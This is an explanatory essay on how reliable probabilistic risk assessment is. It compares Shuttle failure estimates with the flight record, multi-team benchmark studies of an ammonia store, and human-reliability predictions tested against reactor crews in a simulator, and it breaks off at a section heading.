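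NASA preferred qualitative methods for the Shuttle. Engineers asked what would happen if each part failed, and kept a list of critical items. The list did not rank the items by how likely they were to fail, so a very reliable part with no backup could get more attention than several unreliable parts that backed each other up. After the Challenger accident, a review lengthened the list from 2,369 items to 4,686, which made it even harder to decide which items to address first.

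### Estimates before Challenger

NASA still quoted failure probabilities, but based them mostly on opinion. Its experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis. NASA required outside analysts to use such opinions as data, so their early studies predicted the loss of one Shuttle in several thousand flights. Managers also gave 1 in 100,000 for the main engines and for the whole vehicle. These figures cannot all be right, because the risk to the vehicle includes the risks from the boosters and the engines.

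NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a congressional hearing after the accident that 1 in 100,000 was a "design objective" based on engineering judgement. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* also quotes him explaining that NASA did not calculate the figure because its Apollo estimates had been "so pessimistic that we threw away the study". Using a design objective as an estimate assumes that the engineers achieved it.

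Outside analysts looked instead at the record of earlier solid rockets. According to Jones, one contractor found a failure rate of about 1 in 40, but the study's sponsor at NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. An Air Force review complained that no quantitative evidence justified the change, and thought the rate was about 1 in 100, based on the record. A federal panel that assessed launches carrying plutonium estimated 1 in 1,000 from the record of 1,903 solid-rocket launches. Its Pentagon member testified that the panel could not "stretch" the data far enough to match NASA's number.

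Even the analysts who used flight records therefore disagreed by a factor of 25, presumably because they gave the Shuttle different amounts of credit for newer technology and extra care. Silveira objected that the panel's figure ignored such improvements. He had a point, but the improvements would have had to make the boosters a hundred times safer than the panel thought.

### Feynman's appendix

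The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

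Feynman started his estimate for the boosters from a count by the range safety officer, Louis Ullian, who found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets, or about 1 in 25. The count included early flights of new designs, so Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets. He thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so even a failure rate of 1 in 100 per booster meant about 1 in 50 per flight.

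NASA had argued that these rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noted that NASA supported this argument with its own history of successful missions, after refusing to use the history of rockets.

The main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, mostly on test stands, and had failed seriously about 16 times. Thirteen of the failures came in the first half of that time, so the engines were improving. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this is one surprise for every 500 times an engine flies a mission. The Shuttle had three engines but could survive some engine failures, and he concluded that the risk from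 surprises alone was probably no lower than 1 in 500 per flight. Known but unsolved problems would add to that risk. The manufacturer's engineers estimated the total engine risk at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's engineers at the Marshall center estimated it at 1 in 300.

Feynman was most critical of how officials interpreted partial failures. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on several earlier flights, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. A test had shown that a ring would not fail until it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. He compared the officials' confidence to that of someone who has survived the first shot in Russian roulette. Officials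 also relied on a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements used to derive it were twice what it predicted.

He accepted that no practical number of flights could confirm a risk of 1 in 100,000. But if the risk was much higher, near failures should appear fairly soon, and some had already appeared. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later Bayesian analysis by Kaplan, which showed that the near misses before Challenger could have revealed a much higher risk than NASA assumed.

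Although Feynman distrusted some of NASA's work, he thought its software checking was excellent, because a separate group tested each release the way a hostile customer might and treated any error it found as very serious.

### What two losses show

The table compares the Shuttle's final record with estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle. The Wiggins and Weatherwax figures come from outside analyses listed in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014).

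| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Wiggins, low end | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Wiggins, high end | 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| Engineers, as reported by Feynman | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |

Management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was already untenable after Challenger. It implied a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing a Shuttle in the first 25 flights, whereas a risk of 1 in 100 per flight implied a 22% chance.

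The 24 successful flights before Challenger were much weaker evidence for management's figure than the loss was against it. Each success was about 1% more likely if management was right than if the engineers were, while a loss was a thousand times more likely if the engineers were right. Suppose someone at the first launch was 99% confident in management's figure and gave the remaining 1% to the engineers'. After 24 successes, their confidence in management's figure would have risen to 99.2%. After Challenger, it would have dropped to 11%. Making up for that one loss would have taken about 690 successful flights in a row.

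So one early accident is enough to refute a very low estimate, while a run of successes barely supports it. But the accident doesn't establish the actual risk. Even two losses in 135 flights give a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 for the average risk per flight, which includes both the engineers' figure and Weatherwax's.

Challenger is also not a fair test of the engineers' estimates, because Feynman reported them after the accident. The 110 flights after Challenger are a fairer test. At 1 in 100, the expected number of losses over those flights was 1.1, and NASA lost one Shuttle. This fits well, but NASA had redesigned the boosters after Challenger, so the engineers' estimate was for a slightly different vehicle.

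### The assessments after 1986

NASA returned to PRA gradually, first paying for two trial studies of single systems. These found that a few critical items accounted for most of the risk and that earlier reviews had missed several important ways the systems could fail. One study also showed that backups could add risk. An extra power unit gave the Shuttle a spare, but its hydrazine fuel could leak and catch fire.

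The government then required an independent study before NASA could launch the Galileo probe, which carried plutonium. The study's median estimate of the chance of a Shuttle failure was 1 in 78 for the ascent alone. A PRA of the whole mission in 1995 gave a range from 1 in 230 to 1 in 76, and The New York Times reported a consultant's estimate of 1 in 145 from the same year. A more limited study in 1998 gave 1 in 234.

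These estimates differ by at most a factor of about three, and the flight record is too short to show which is most accurate. At a risk of 1 in 145 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in the about 60 flights after 1995 was about a third. At 1 in 234, the chance of a loss in the 42 flights after 1998 was still 16%.

Analysts also estimated in the early 1990s that the tiles on the Shuttle's underside accounted for about 10% of its total risk. Two tiles had come off in flight by then, one after debris, probably insulation from the external tank, hit it. The analysts pointed out that different NASA centers managed the tank and the tiles. Columbia was later lost to a similar strike, although the foam insulation hit the panels on the front of the wing rather than the tiles.

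After that accident, the calculated risk went up sharply. A 2006 version of NASA's PRA put it at 1 in 67. Debris during launch alone contributed 1 in 250, almost as much as the 1998 study had given for all causes together. By 2009 NASA had reduced the loss of foam and added inspections, repairs and a rescue plan. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues then calculated a risk of 1 in 85, with a range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*. They put the risk of catastrophic engine failure at 1 in 652, not far from Feynman's rough guess.

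They wrote that their result agreed closely with the record at the time, which was two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because they knew about both accidents when they built the model. The Shuttle was also much safer in 2009 than when it first flew, according to NASA's later analysis, so its risk should have been well below the historical average.

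### How risky the first flights had been

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the current PRA, adjusted for the design at the time, to calculate the risk of important earlier flights. The estimated risk was 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 10 for some of the other early flights. Over the whole programme the risk fell almost tenfold, but in steps. It hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had fixed the main dangers. Changes after Challenger cut it by about 40%. It later rose by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris began hitting the Shuttle.

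Hamlin used 30 years of hindsight, including what investigators had learned from the two accidents. Benjamin and colleagues tried to remove that knowledge by replacing the early risks of booster failure and launch debris with the much lower present-day values. They concluded that a detailed PRA just before Challenger would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about five. If the true risk was 1 in 10, such a PRA would have given about 1 in 50. Even with that serious error, the estimate would have been 2,000 times management's figure, and it might well have changed how NASA treated the eroded O-rings.

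The reconstruction is hard to check. A risk of 1 in 10 per flight implies an average of 2.5 losses in the first 25 flights, more than the two NASA suffered in all 135. But even at that risk, the chance of at most one loss in the first 25 flights is 27%. NASA may have been lucky, or the analysts may have overestimated dangers that they knew had destroyed two Shuttles. They could also have missed dangers that never caused an accident.

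Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin for risks that analysts have missed or underrated. For a new system built under pressures like the Shuttle's, the margin is about four times the calculated risk, so the total is about five times the calculated risk. They would drop the margin after about 125 flights, provided the risk has levelled off.

### Artemis

NASA declined to give an overall risk figure for Artemis II, its first crewed flight around the Moon since Apollo. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Now Targeting April 1 for Artemis II’s Launch Around The Moon* (2026) reports that officials explained at a March 2026 briefing that the rocket had flown only once and that they had estimates only for its components and systems. For the uncrewed Artemis I in 2022, NASA gave a figure of 1 in 125 for the Orion spacecraft, according to KRDO.

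John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, offered a rough comparison instead. He said that about half of new rockets fail on their first flight, and that a programme that launches regularly might expect a failure rate of 1 in 50 by its second or third flight. He placed Artemis II somewhere between those rates. Wall (2026), in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, also reports his doubts about NASA's models, which rank small meteoroids and orbital debris as the biggest danger to crews, although both Shuttle accidents began during launch. The Shuttle record is consistent with that ranking. The 2009 PRA put the risk from such impacts at 1 in 277 per flight, which gives a 61% chance of losing no Shuttle to them in 135 flights.

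For the first Artemis landings, the inspector general reported that month that NASA's threshold for the risk of losing a crew was 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. That leaves about 1 in 120 for the rest of the journey. These figures are requirements, much like Silveira's design objective, although Wall describes them as estimates of the risk. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* found gaps in the planned tests and in the analysis of how a crew might survive an accident, and NASA would have no way to rescue a crew stranded on the Moon.

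With the margin that Benjamin and colleagues suggest, the risk estimated in a PRA would have to be 1 in 150 to meet the overall threshold of 1 in 30. Showing with 95% confidence, from flights alone, that the landings met this threshold would take about 90 missions without losing a crew. In early 2026, NASA hoped to fly the first two missions in 2028.

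## An ammonia store: seven teams assess the same plant

The Shuttle flew often enough for two accidents to refute the most optimistic predictions about it. A single chemical plant will probably never provide such a test, because its worst accidents may be thousands or millions of years apart. But researchers can still run a benchmark exercise, in which several teams assess the same plant, and see how far their answers differ.

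When two estimates of the same thing differ by a factor of R, at least one must be wrong by a factor of √R or more. Suppose one team expects a pipe to burst once in 100 years and another expects it to burst once in a million years. If the true figure is once in 10,000 years, both are wrong by a factor of 100. If it is anything else, one of them is further off. Agreement doesn't limit the error, because the teams may have taken the same wrong number from the same handbook.

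### The plant and the teams

A European project called ASSURANCE ran a benchmark exercise from May 1998 to April 2001. The plant stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). Its largest tank held 15,000 tonnes of liquid ammonia at −33°C, and ten smaller tanks held 100 tonnes each under pressure. Ships, trucks and a pipeline brought the ammonia in. The owners wanted to stay anonymous, so the organisers invented the surroundings and the weather. The organisers also placed more people nearby than lived near the real plant.

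The seven teams came from six countries and included Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the University of Bologna. They all received the same documents and could ask the staff questions. They visited the site for two days, according to Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*.

Each team first listed what could go wrong, and all the lists included the most important accidents. Each team then calculated frequencies and consequences with its own methods and data. To make the results comparable, all the teams also assessed the same eleven accidents. Six teams estimated probabilities, while the seventh counted how many independent things would have to go wrong for each accident to happen. Finally, the teams repeated some of the calculations using common assumptions.

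### How far apart the estimates were

The table gives the lowest and highest estimates from the six teams that used probabilities, though not every team gave a figure for every accident. The last column shows how far apart the estimates were after the teams adopted common assumptions.

| Accident | Lowest estimate: once in | Highest estimate: once in | Highest ÷ lowest | After common assumptions |
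|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 6.7 million years | 270 years | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 50 million years | 2,500 years | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 29 million years | 4,300 years | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 240,000 years | 170 years | 1,400 | 620 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 4.3 million years | 18,000 years | 250 | 250 |
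| Truck's tank ruptures | 670 million years | 4.3 million years | 150 | 3,100 |
| 20-inch pipe breaks | 1.1 million years | 11,000 years | 100 | 15 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 million years | 1 million years | 100 | 50 |
| 8-inch supply pipe leaks badly | 200,000 years | 4,800 years | 42 | 26 |
| One of the pressurised tanks ruptures | 2 million years | 77,000 years | 26 | 29 |
| 4-inch pipe to the fertiliser plant breaks | 17,000 years | 1,400 years | 12 | 19 |

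If the teams were all estimating the same thing, at least one estimate for the 10-inch pipe must have been wrong by a factor of about 140. But they weren't. Most of them multiplied the length of the pipe by a failure rate per metre and by the fraction of the year in which the pipe was in use. Team 4 considered 100 metres of pipe that carried ammonia for only 20 hours a year, and its calculation was

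100 × 10⁻⁷ × 20/8,760 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per year

Team 7 considered 900 metres in use all year, with twice the failure rate:

900 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 1 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per year

The second result is about 7,900 times the first. The length accounts for a factor of 9, the failure rate for a factor of 2, and the hours in use for a factor of 438. The highest estimate came from Team 3, which considered only 10 metres. At the ordinary failure rate, that stretch would break about once in a million years, but the team added a much larger figure for damage from external impact.

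For the second round, the organisers told everyone to assume 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year. The highest estimate was then only six times the lowest. Three of the five teams that assessed this pipe had used the same failure rate per metre, and the other two had used rates within a factor of about two of it, so fixing the length and hours removed most of the disagreement. The closer agreement does not show that the shared rate was right.

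Lauridsen and colleagues attribute part of the original gap to the exercise itself, because the staff had little involvement and the descriptions of some accidents were ambiguous. That is a reasonable explanation for the differences in pipe lengths, which an analyst working for the plant could have measured. It is less convincing for the choice of data. Two teams took failure rates for the refrigerated tank from the same source, but their figures differed by a factor of 50 because they classified the tank's outer wall differently.

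### The truck arm and the limits of common assumptions

Common assumptions hardly brought the teams' estimates for the truck unloading arm closer together. Team 3 had divided the accident into four possible causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Only the first had published failure data. The team guessed how likely the other three were, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without Team 3, the estimates differ by a factor of 40.

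Team 3's figure could still be right, although Lauridsen and colleagues call it exceptionally pessimistic. Trucks can move at the wrong moment, and if a team leaves this out because nobody has published a rate for it, the team is in effect assuming that it rarely happens.

Records could help to settle this disagreement. At ten deliveries a year, Team 3 expected one break or disconnection in about 4,800 deliveries, while the lowest estimate implied one in 67 million. By the rule of three, about 14,000 deliveries without such accidents at similar terminals would be enough to reject Team 3's figure, but supporting the lowest estimate would take 200 million deliveries.

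According to Lauridsen and colleagues, using the same assumptions reduced the gaps between the teams' estimates to one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck arm. In their own figures, though, the highest estimate was still more than a hundred times the lowest for four of the eleven accidents. For the truck's tank, the gap grew from 150-fold to 3,100-fold because Team 5 raised its estimate by a factor of more than 600.

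### Consequences and decisions

The teams also disagreed about what would happen after a release. If a ship's tank ruptured and ammonia spilled onto the water, some would dissolve and the rest would evaporate. The teams' estimates of the share that would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. They also estimated how far the cloud would travel in the least favourable weather before it became too weak to kill 1% of people exposed for half an hour. Those estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

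Some results differed because the teams defined terms differently. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the whole tank would vanish in an instant, while others assumed that the surrounding concrete wall would hold the liquid. One team assumed that 40% of the roof would break.

Such results can decide where people may build houses. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* notes that the Netherlands and Flanders apply numerical risk limits to both new and existing sites. At the time of ASSURANCE, the Dutch limit for a new plant was a one in a million chance per year of killing someone who was always at the same spot. Depending on the team, the area above this limit extended an average of 820 to 1,676 metres from the plant. For existing plants, the limit was ten times higher, and the boundary was at 125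 to 1,310 metres.

The distances differ by a factor of two, much less than most of the frequencies do, presumably because risk falls steeply with distance and many accidents contribute to the total. A twofold difference could still seriously affect anyone who owned land between the two lines.

All six teams agreed that the plant broke the Dutch rule on accidents with many deaths. For accidents expected once in 100,000 years, the rule allowed 10 deaths, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000. They agreed despite this range because the organisers had put so many imaginary people next to the plant. With a more realistic population, some estimates might have fallen below the limit and others above it.

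### Other exercises with similar results

Before ASSURANCE, 11 teams took part in an exercise that ran from 1988 to 1990. It also involved an ammonia store, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. Markert and colleagues report that the teams' results differed greatly, but the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail, which was one reason for running ASSURANCE. Rae and colleagues reviewed these exercises and a later one, and found that differences of more than a thousandfold were common and that some reached a millionfold.

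In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, Ham, Marangon and colleagues describe another European project, in which nine organisations assessed an imaginary hydrogen filling station. Two of them used a risk matrix, a coloured grid that combines how likely an accident is with how bad it would be. One put more than 20 accidents in the red zone, while the other put all of its accidents in the green zone, meaning the station needed no further safety measures. They had divided the grid's axes differently, so their colours meant different things.

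The organisations also disagreed about how often leaking hydrogen catches fire. TNO assumed that it always would, but the Norwegian company DNV assumed that as many as 85% of indoor leaks would not ignite. This disagreement comes partly from a gap in scientific knowledge that experiments could narrow, as with the evaporation of ammonia on water.

### Testing the gas-cloud models

Researchers can test one part of the calculation for an ammonia store directly, by releasing ammonia on purpose and measuring where it goes instead of waiting for a tank to rupture. They did this in the Desert Tortoise trials in the Nevada desert in 1983, with releases of 10 to 41 tonnes, and again in the FLADIS trials in the 1990s.

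Between 2021 and 2024, twenty-one groups from Europe and North America used their models to reproduce six of these releases. According to ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III (JRIII) Model Inter-Comparison Exercise*, a page from a British committee on dispersion modelling, the organisers supplied the conditions of each release, and the groups calculated the highest concentration at various distances. They submitted 27 sets of results, using methods that ranged from simple formulas to detailed simulations of the airflow. The organisers published their final summary in 2025.

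Unlike the ASSURANCE teams, these groups had measurements to compare their answers with. Among other checks, the organisers calculated how often a prediction came within a factor of two of the measured value. Nobody could check the accident frequencies this way, because nobody knows the true ones. Five groups ran versions of the same program, PHAST, so the organisers could also see how much results varied between users of similar software. Lauridsen and colleagues note that in earlier benchmark exercises, different analysts had obtained significantly different results from the same program.

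The trials test the models under favourable conditions. Their data had been public for decades, so developers could have adjusted their models to fit them. The groups also received inputs that a risk analyst has to estimate. Even with these inputs, some predictions turned out to depend on the assumed shape of the vapour cloud at its source, and the organisers had to revise their instructions. All the releases were of ammonia stored under pressure, so they do not directly test predictions for refrigerated ammonia spilling onto water, the case in which the ASSURANCE teams' distances differed most. The planned Jack Rabbit III trials in the United States will include new ammonia releases.

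### Three claims for PRA

Rae and colleagues used the benchmark exercises to judge three claims people make for PRA. The strongest is that its final number is accurate enough to support decisions, such as whether a plant meets a limit. The next is that PRA improves safety more than similar methods that don't use numbers. The weakest is that it does some good.

They reject the first claim. Suppose the limit for a dangerous fault is 1 in a million per hour and a PRA gives 0.8 in a million. The system breaks the limit if the true rate is more than 25% higher than the estimate. An error that small can't be detected with a method whose users produce estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

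However, the further a calculated risk is from the limit, the less accurate it needs to be. A calculated risk 10,000 times below the limit could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and still lead to the right decision. In ASSURANCE, the teams' estimates of the number of deaths differed a hundredfold without affecting their verdict on the plant. The first claim is therefore false about PRA in general, but some individual decisions may be safe even with a very inaccurate number.

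Rae and colleagues call the second claim unsupported. Many practitioners believe that quantifying risks has helped them, but without a comparison group they can't know whether a cheaper method would have helped as much. The third claim is plausible, but it is a weak defence of a technique that takes so much time and money.

Defenders of PRA often reply that the failures come from bad analyses and that good ones are reliable. To make that distinction usable, Rae and colleagues compiled a list of flaws and sorted it into four levels:

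| Level | State of the analysis | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody can tell what the analysts did | The report doesn't say which parts of the plant it covers |
| 2 | Errors outweigh the uncertainty that the analysts set out to measure | The analysts left out human error or natural disasters |
| 3 | Errors are about as large as that uncertainty | The analysts treated dependent failures as independent |
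| 4 | Competent people can still disagree | Existing studies don't cover the doses or temperatures in question |

They checked the list of flaws against nine published peer reviews, including the Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study. All but two appeared in at least one review.

The most extreme result they had seen in their own work was a probability of 10⁻⁷² that a mechanical containment system would fail when needed. The analysts had assumed that twelve bolts would fail independently. Giving each bolt a one in a million chance of failure produces this number. But if 1% of a bolt's failures had a cause that broke all twelve, the probability would be 10⁻⁸, which is 10⁶⁴ times higher.

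Analysts can also miss a hazard entirely. Rae and colleagues cite a study by Suokas and Pyy, who compared the hazards analysts had listed for several chemical plants with the accidents and incidents of the following years. The lists had significant gaps. They covered physical failures best and problems of management and design worst.

A peer reviewer can find many of these flaws in a single report, but only if the analysts have recorded their assumptions. The ASSURANCE organisers could explain the different results for the 10-inch pipe because they had seven reports to compare. Someone who read only Team 4's result would have had no reason to suspect that other experts would put the figure thousands of times higher.

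### Whether the rankings are more reliable

Apostolakis, an MIT professor who also advised the NRC on reactor safety, defends PRA in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003) without relying on the final number. He argues that analysts use PRA to find out how a system can fail and which failures matter most. Decision-makers weigh the results only after independent experts have reviewed them, and they also consider traditional safety rules. He concedes that PRA handles some causes badly or not at all, including software, safety culture and crew mistakes that make an accident worse.

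In one of his examples, engineers had listed 313 ways in which the Shuttle's auxiliary power units could fail and marked 106 as critical. A PRA attributed 99% of the risk to 20 of the 313, including two that the engineers had not marked as critical. In another example, a PRA of an incinerator for chemical weapons found that vapour could build up and ignite in an airlock. The plant was still under construction, so engineers added a vent and limited how long anything could stay in the airlock.

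The airlock discovery would have been valuable whatever probability the analysts gave it. But the "99% of the risk" claim about the power units depends on the same kind of failure rates as the final number, so it holds only if the analysts got the relative sizes of those rates roughly right.

Lauridsen and colleagues concluded from the ASSURANCE results that relative sizes were more reliable. They reported that the six teams fully agreed on the least likely accident, the rupture of a truck's tank, and nearly agreed on the most likely ones. In the first round, four of the six teams ranked an accident at the ship unloading arm as the most likely. After the recalculation, all six did. Random rankings would produce that agreement less than once in 100,000 tries.

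Their tables show less agreement than this summary suggests. In the first round, Team 4 gave its lowest figure to the 10-inch pipe rather than the truck's tank, while Team 5 put the same pipe at the top of its list. In the second round, Teams 3 and 5 put the refrigerated tank last, and Team 5 moved the truck's tank from last place to fourth out of eleven. The team that counted barriers differed even more, rating the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship unloading arm among the least likely, though it had not considered how strong each barrier was.

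The teams agreed more on the rankings than on the numbers, mainly about which accidents were most and least likely. This somewhat supports Apostolakis, but an experienced engineer might have guessed without any calculation that an arm which people keep connecting and disconnecting will fail more often than a steel tank. The agreement is also only about how likely the accidents are. Deciding which to prevent first also requires estimating their consequences, and the teams disagreed widely about those.

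A team can rank the accidents correctly even if its estimates are wrong, depending on the kind of error. Team 3 gave the highest estimate for nine of the eleven accidents. If its figures were all too high by the same factor, its ranking would still be right. Errors that affect only some accidents, such as a wrong pipe length, can easily change the order.

### Engineers who would drop PRA

In *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, Miller (2018) applies a similar argument to choosing between safety measures. Suppose two options have calculated risks of 5 and 4, and each figure could be wrong by 1 in either direction. The true difference could be anything from 3 in favour of the second option to 1 in favour of the first. If both figures are ten times too high for the same reason, the order is right, but the benefit of choosing the better option is a tenth of what it seems. An engineer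 who compares that benefit with the cost could then spend money on the wrong thing.

Miller spent ten years developing and using PRA models in the oil and gas industry before giving them up. *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer* (Miller, 2022) describes the accident that changed his mind. At a plant full of flammable liquids and gases, the waste water treatment building exploded. A vessel upstream had failed and let hydrocarbons into the water, and a heater that was not explosion-proof ignited the vapour. The models had directed attention to the areas with the most equipment, and this building was outside the zone they marked as risky.

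He also argues that the data cover the wrong events. Most recorded leaks are small and come from worn seals and loose fittings, while major accidents tend to come from causes such as design errors and mistakes in isolating equipment. Because the models count flanges as places where leaks start, some designers have replaced them with welded joints to lower the calculated risk. Miller thinks this can make a plant less safe, because flanges make equipment easier to isolate and maintain.

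He recommends replacing PRA with a written argument that explains the hazards, their causes and the controls, and why further measures would not be worth their cost. He says this approach was always successful and saved money. But he does not compare accident rates at plants that used the two approaches, so his evidence has the same weakness as the evidence for PRA. A written argument could also have missed the water-treatment building if nobody had thought of it.

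Miller goes too far when he calls PRA models random number generators over a range of four orders of magnitude, because random numbers would not have led all six ASSURANCE teams to put the same accident first. But Miller also looked back over his projects and concluded that PRA had never taught him anything new, whereas Apostolakis lists discoveries that led engineers to change a design. Others would keep the method but revise it, as proposed in the oil-industry paper summarised in JPT's *Quantitative Risk Assessments Are Useful but Have Limitations*.

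A controlled trial could provide better evidence. Researchers could have some teams do a PRA and others use a cheaper method on the same budget, then count the distinct routes to an accident that each team found. Rae and colleagues suggest this kind of count as a measure of usefulness, but they searched for evidence and found no such trial of PRA. Unlike a test of the accident frequencies, the trial would not have to wait for accidents to happen.

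## Control-room errors: predictions compared with crews in a simulator

A reactor PRA includes the probability that a control-room crew will misread a situation or act too late. Nuclear analysts have estimated such probabilities for decades, using methods known as human reliability analysis, although the FAA considers it infeasible to do the same for pilots. Researchers have tested these estimates without waiting for accidents, by comparing them with what crews do in a simulator.

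### Turning a task into a probability

The analyst first defines a failure precisely, such as the crew failing to isolate a leaking component before a deadline. The analyst then judges what would make the task easier or harder, such as time pressure, training or confusing instruments, and converts these judgements into a probability. Many methods take their basic error rates from a 1983 handbook by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) reports that much of the handbook's data came from other industries.

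SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, is simple enough to work through by hand. The analyst splits the task into diagnosis, which covers all the thinking, and action, such as turning a dial. The starting failure rates, for ordinary conditions, are 1 in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, the design of the controls, fitness for duty and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is applied to the starting rate.

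Suppose a crew has to find which part of the plant is leaking and close it off. The table shows how the result depends on the ratings. High stress applies to both diagnosing the leak and closing it off, while the other ratings apply only to diagnosis.

| Analyst's ratings | Diagnosis fails | Action fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything ordinary | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.1% |
| High stress (×2), high complexity (×5) | 0.1 | 0.002 | 10% |
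| High stress, high complexity, extra time (×0.1) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 1.2% |
| High stress, high complexity, misleading instruments (×50) | 0.83 | 0.002 | 84% |

In the last row, the three multipliers come to 500, and 500 × 0.01 would give an impossible probability of 5. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a formula that keeps the result below 1. With a basic probability p and a combined multiplier M, it is

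pM / (p(M − 1) + 1) = 5 / 5.99 ≈ 0.83

Two analysts who agree about stress and complexity can thus get answers that differ by a factor of 70. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, warn that a complex task also takes longer, so an analyst who raises the error probability for both complexity and time may be counting one difficulty twice. They also say that nobody can draw a sharp line between "nominal" and "extra" time, although choosing one rather than the other changes the estimated probability of a diagnosis error tenfold.

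### Fourteen crews at Halden

In 2006, fourteen crews of licensed operators each went through four simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The simulator reproduced a pressurised-water reactor, in which steam generators pass heat from the reactor's water to a second circuit through thin metal tubes.

In two of the accidents, a tube burst and let radioactive water into the second circuit. The crew had to work out which steam generator was leaking, isolate it, and then cool the reactor and lower its pressure. In the easy version, radiation alarms pointed to the leak almost at once. In the hard version, a steam pipe broke at the same moment and the radiation readings were missing.

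In the other two accidents, the steam generators lost their water supply. If the crew could not restore it, they had to cool the reactor directly by pumping in water and letting it out through relief valves. Under their procedure, they had to start this when the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. In the hard version, two of the level gauges stuck slightly above 12% while the steam generators emptied, so a crew that followed the procedure literally would never start.

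Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how the crews would perform. All the teams received the same description of the accidents, procedures and crews, and saw the answers to each other's questions. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* describes how the organisers kept the comparison blind. The crews did not know which accidents to expect, the Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before they saw how the crews had performed.

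*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* gives the number of crews that failed each task:

| Task | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Stop the emergency water injection | 0 of 14 | – |
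| Block a leaking relief valve, with its indicator showing "open" | – | 0 of 7 |
| Block a leaking relief valve, with its indicator showing "closed" | – | 7 of 7 |
| Start direct cooling before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Start direct cooling within the next 25 minutes, after missing the first deadline | – | 0 of 7 |

(Simulator problems reduced the number of usable runs for the water-supply accidents to ten. The NRC's summary also says that all the crews managed the first task in its easy version, so the two accounts differ by one crew.)

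A "failure" was often less serious than it sounds, because the organisers set stricter deadlines than those in most PRAs. Several crews that missed a deadline completed the task soon afterwards and brought the accident under control.

The simulated relief valve failure repeated part of the accident at Three Mile Island, where an indicator also misled the crew about a valve that had stuck open. At Halden, seven crews saw a correct indicator and seven saw a false one. All seven crews with the false indicator failed, and none of the others did. If the indicator had made no difference, the chance of all seven failures falling in that group would have been less than 1 in 3,000. Fourteen crews can therefore be plenty to detect a large effect.

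### What the analysts predicted

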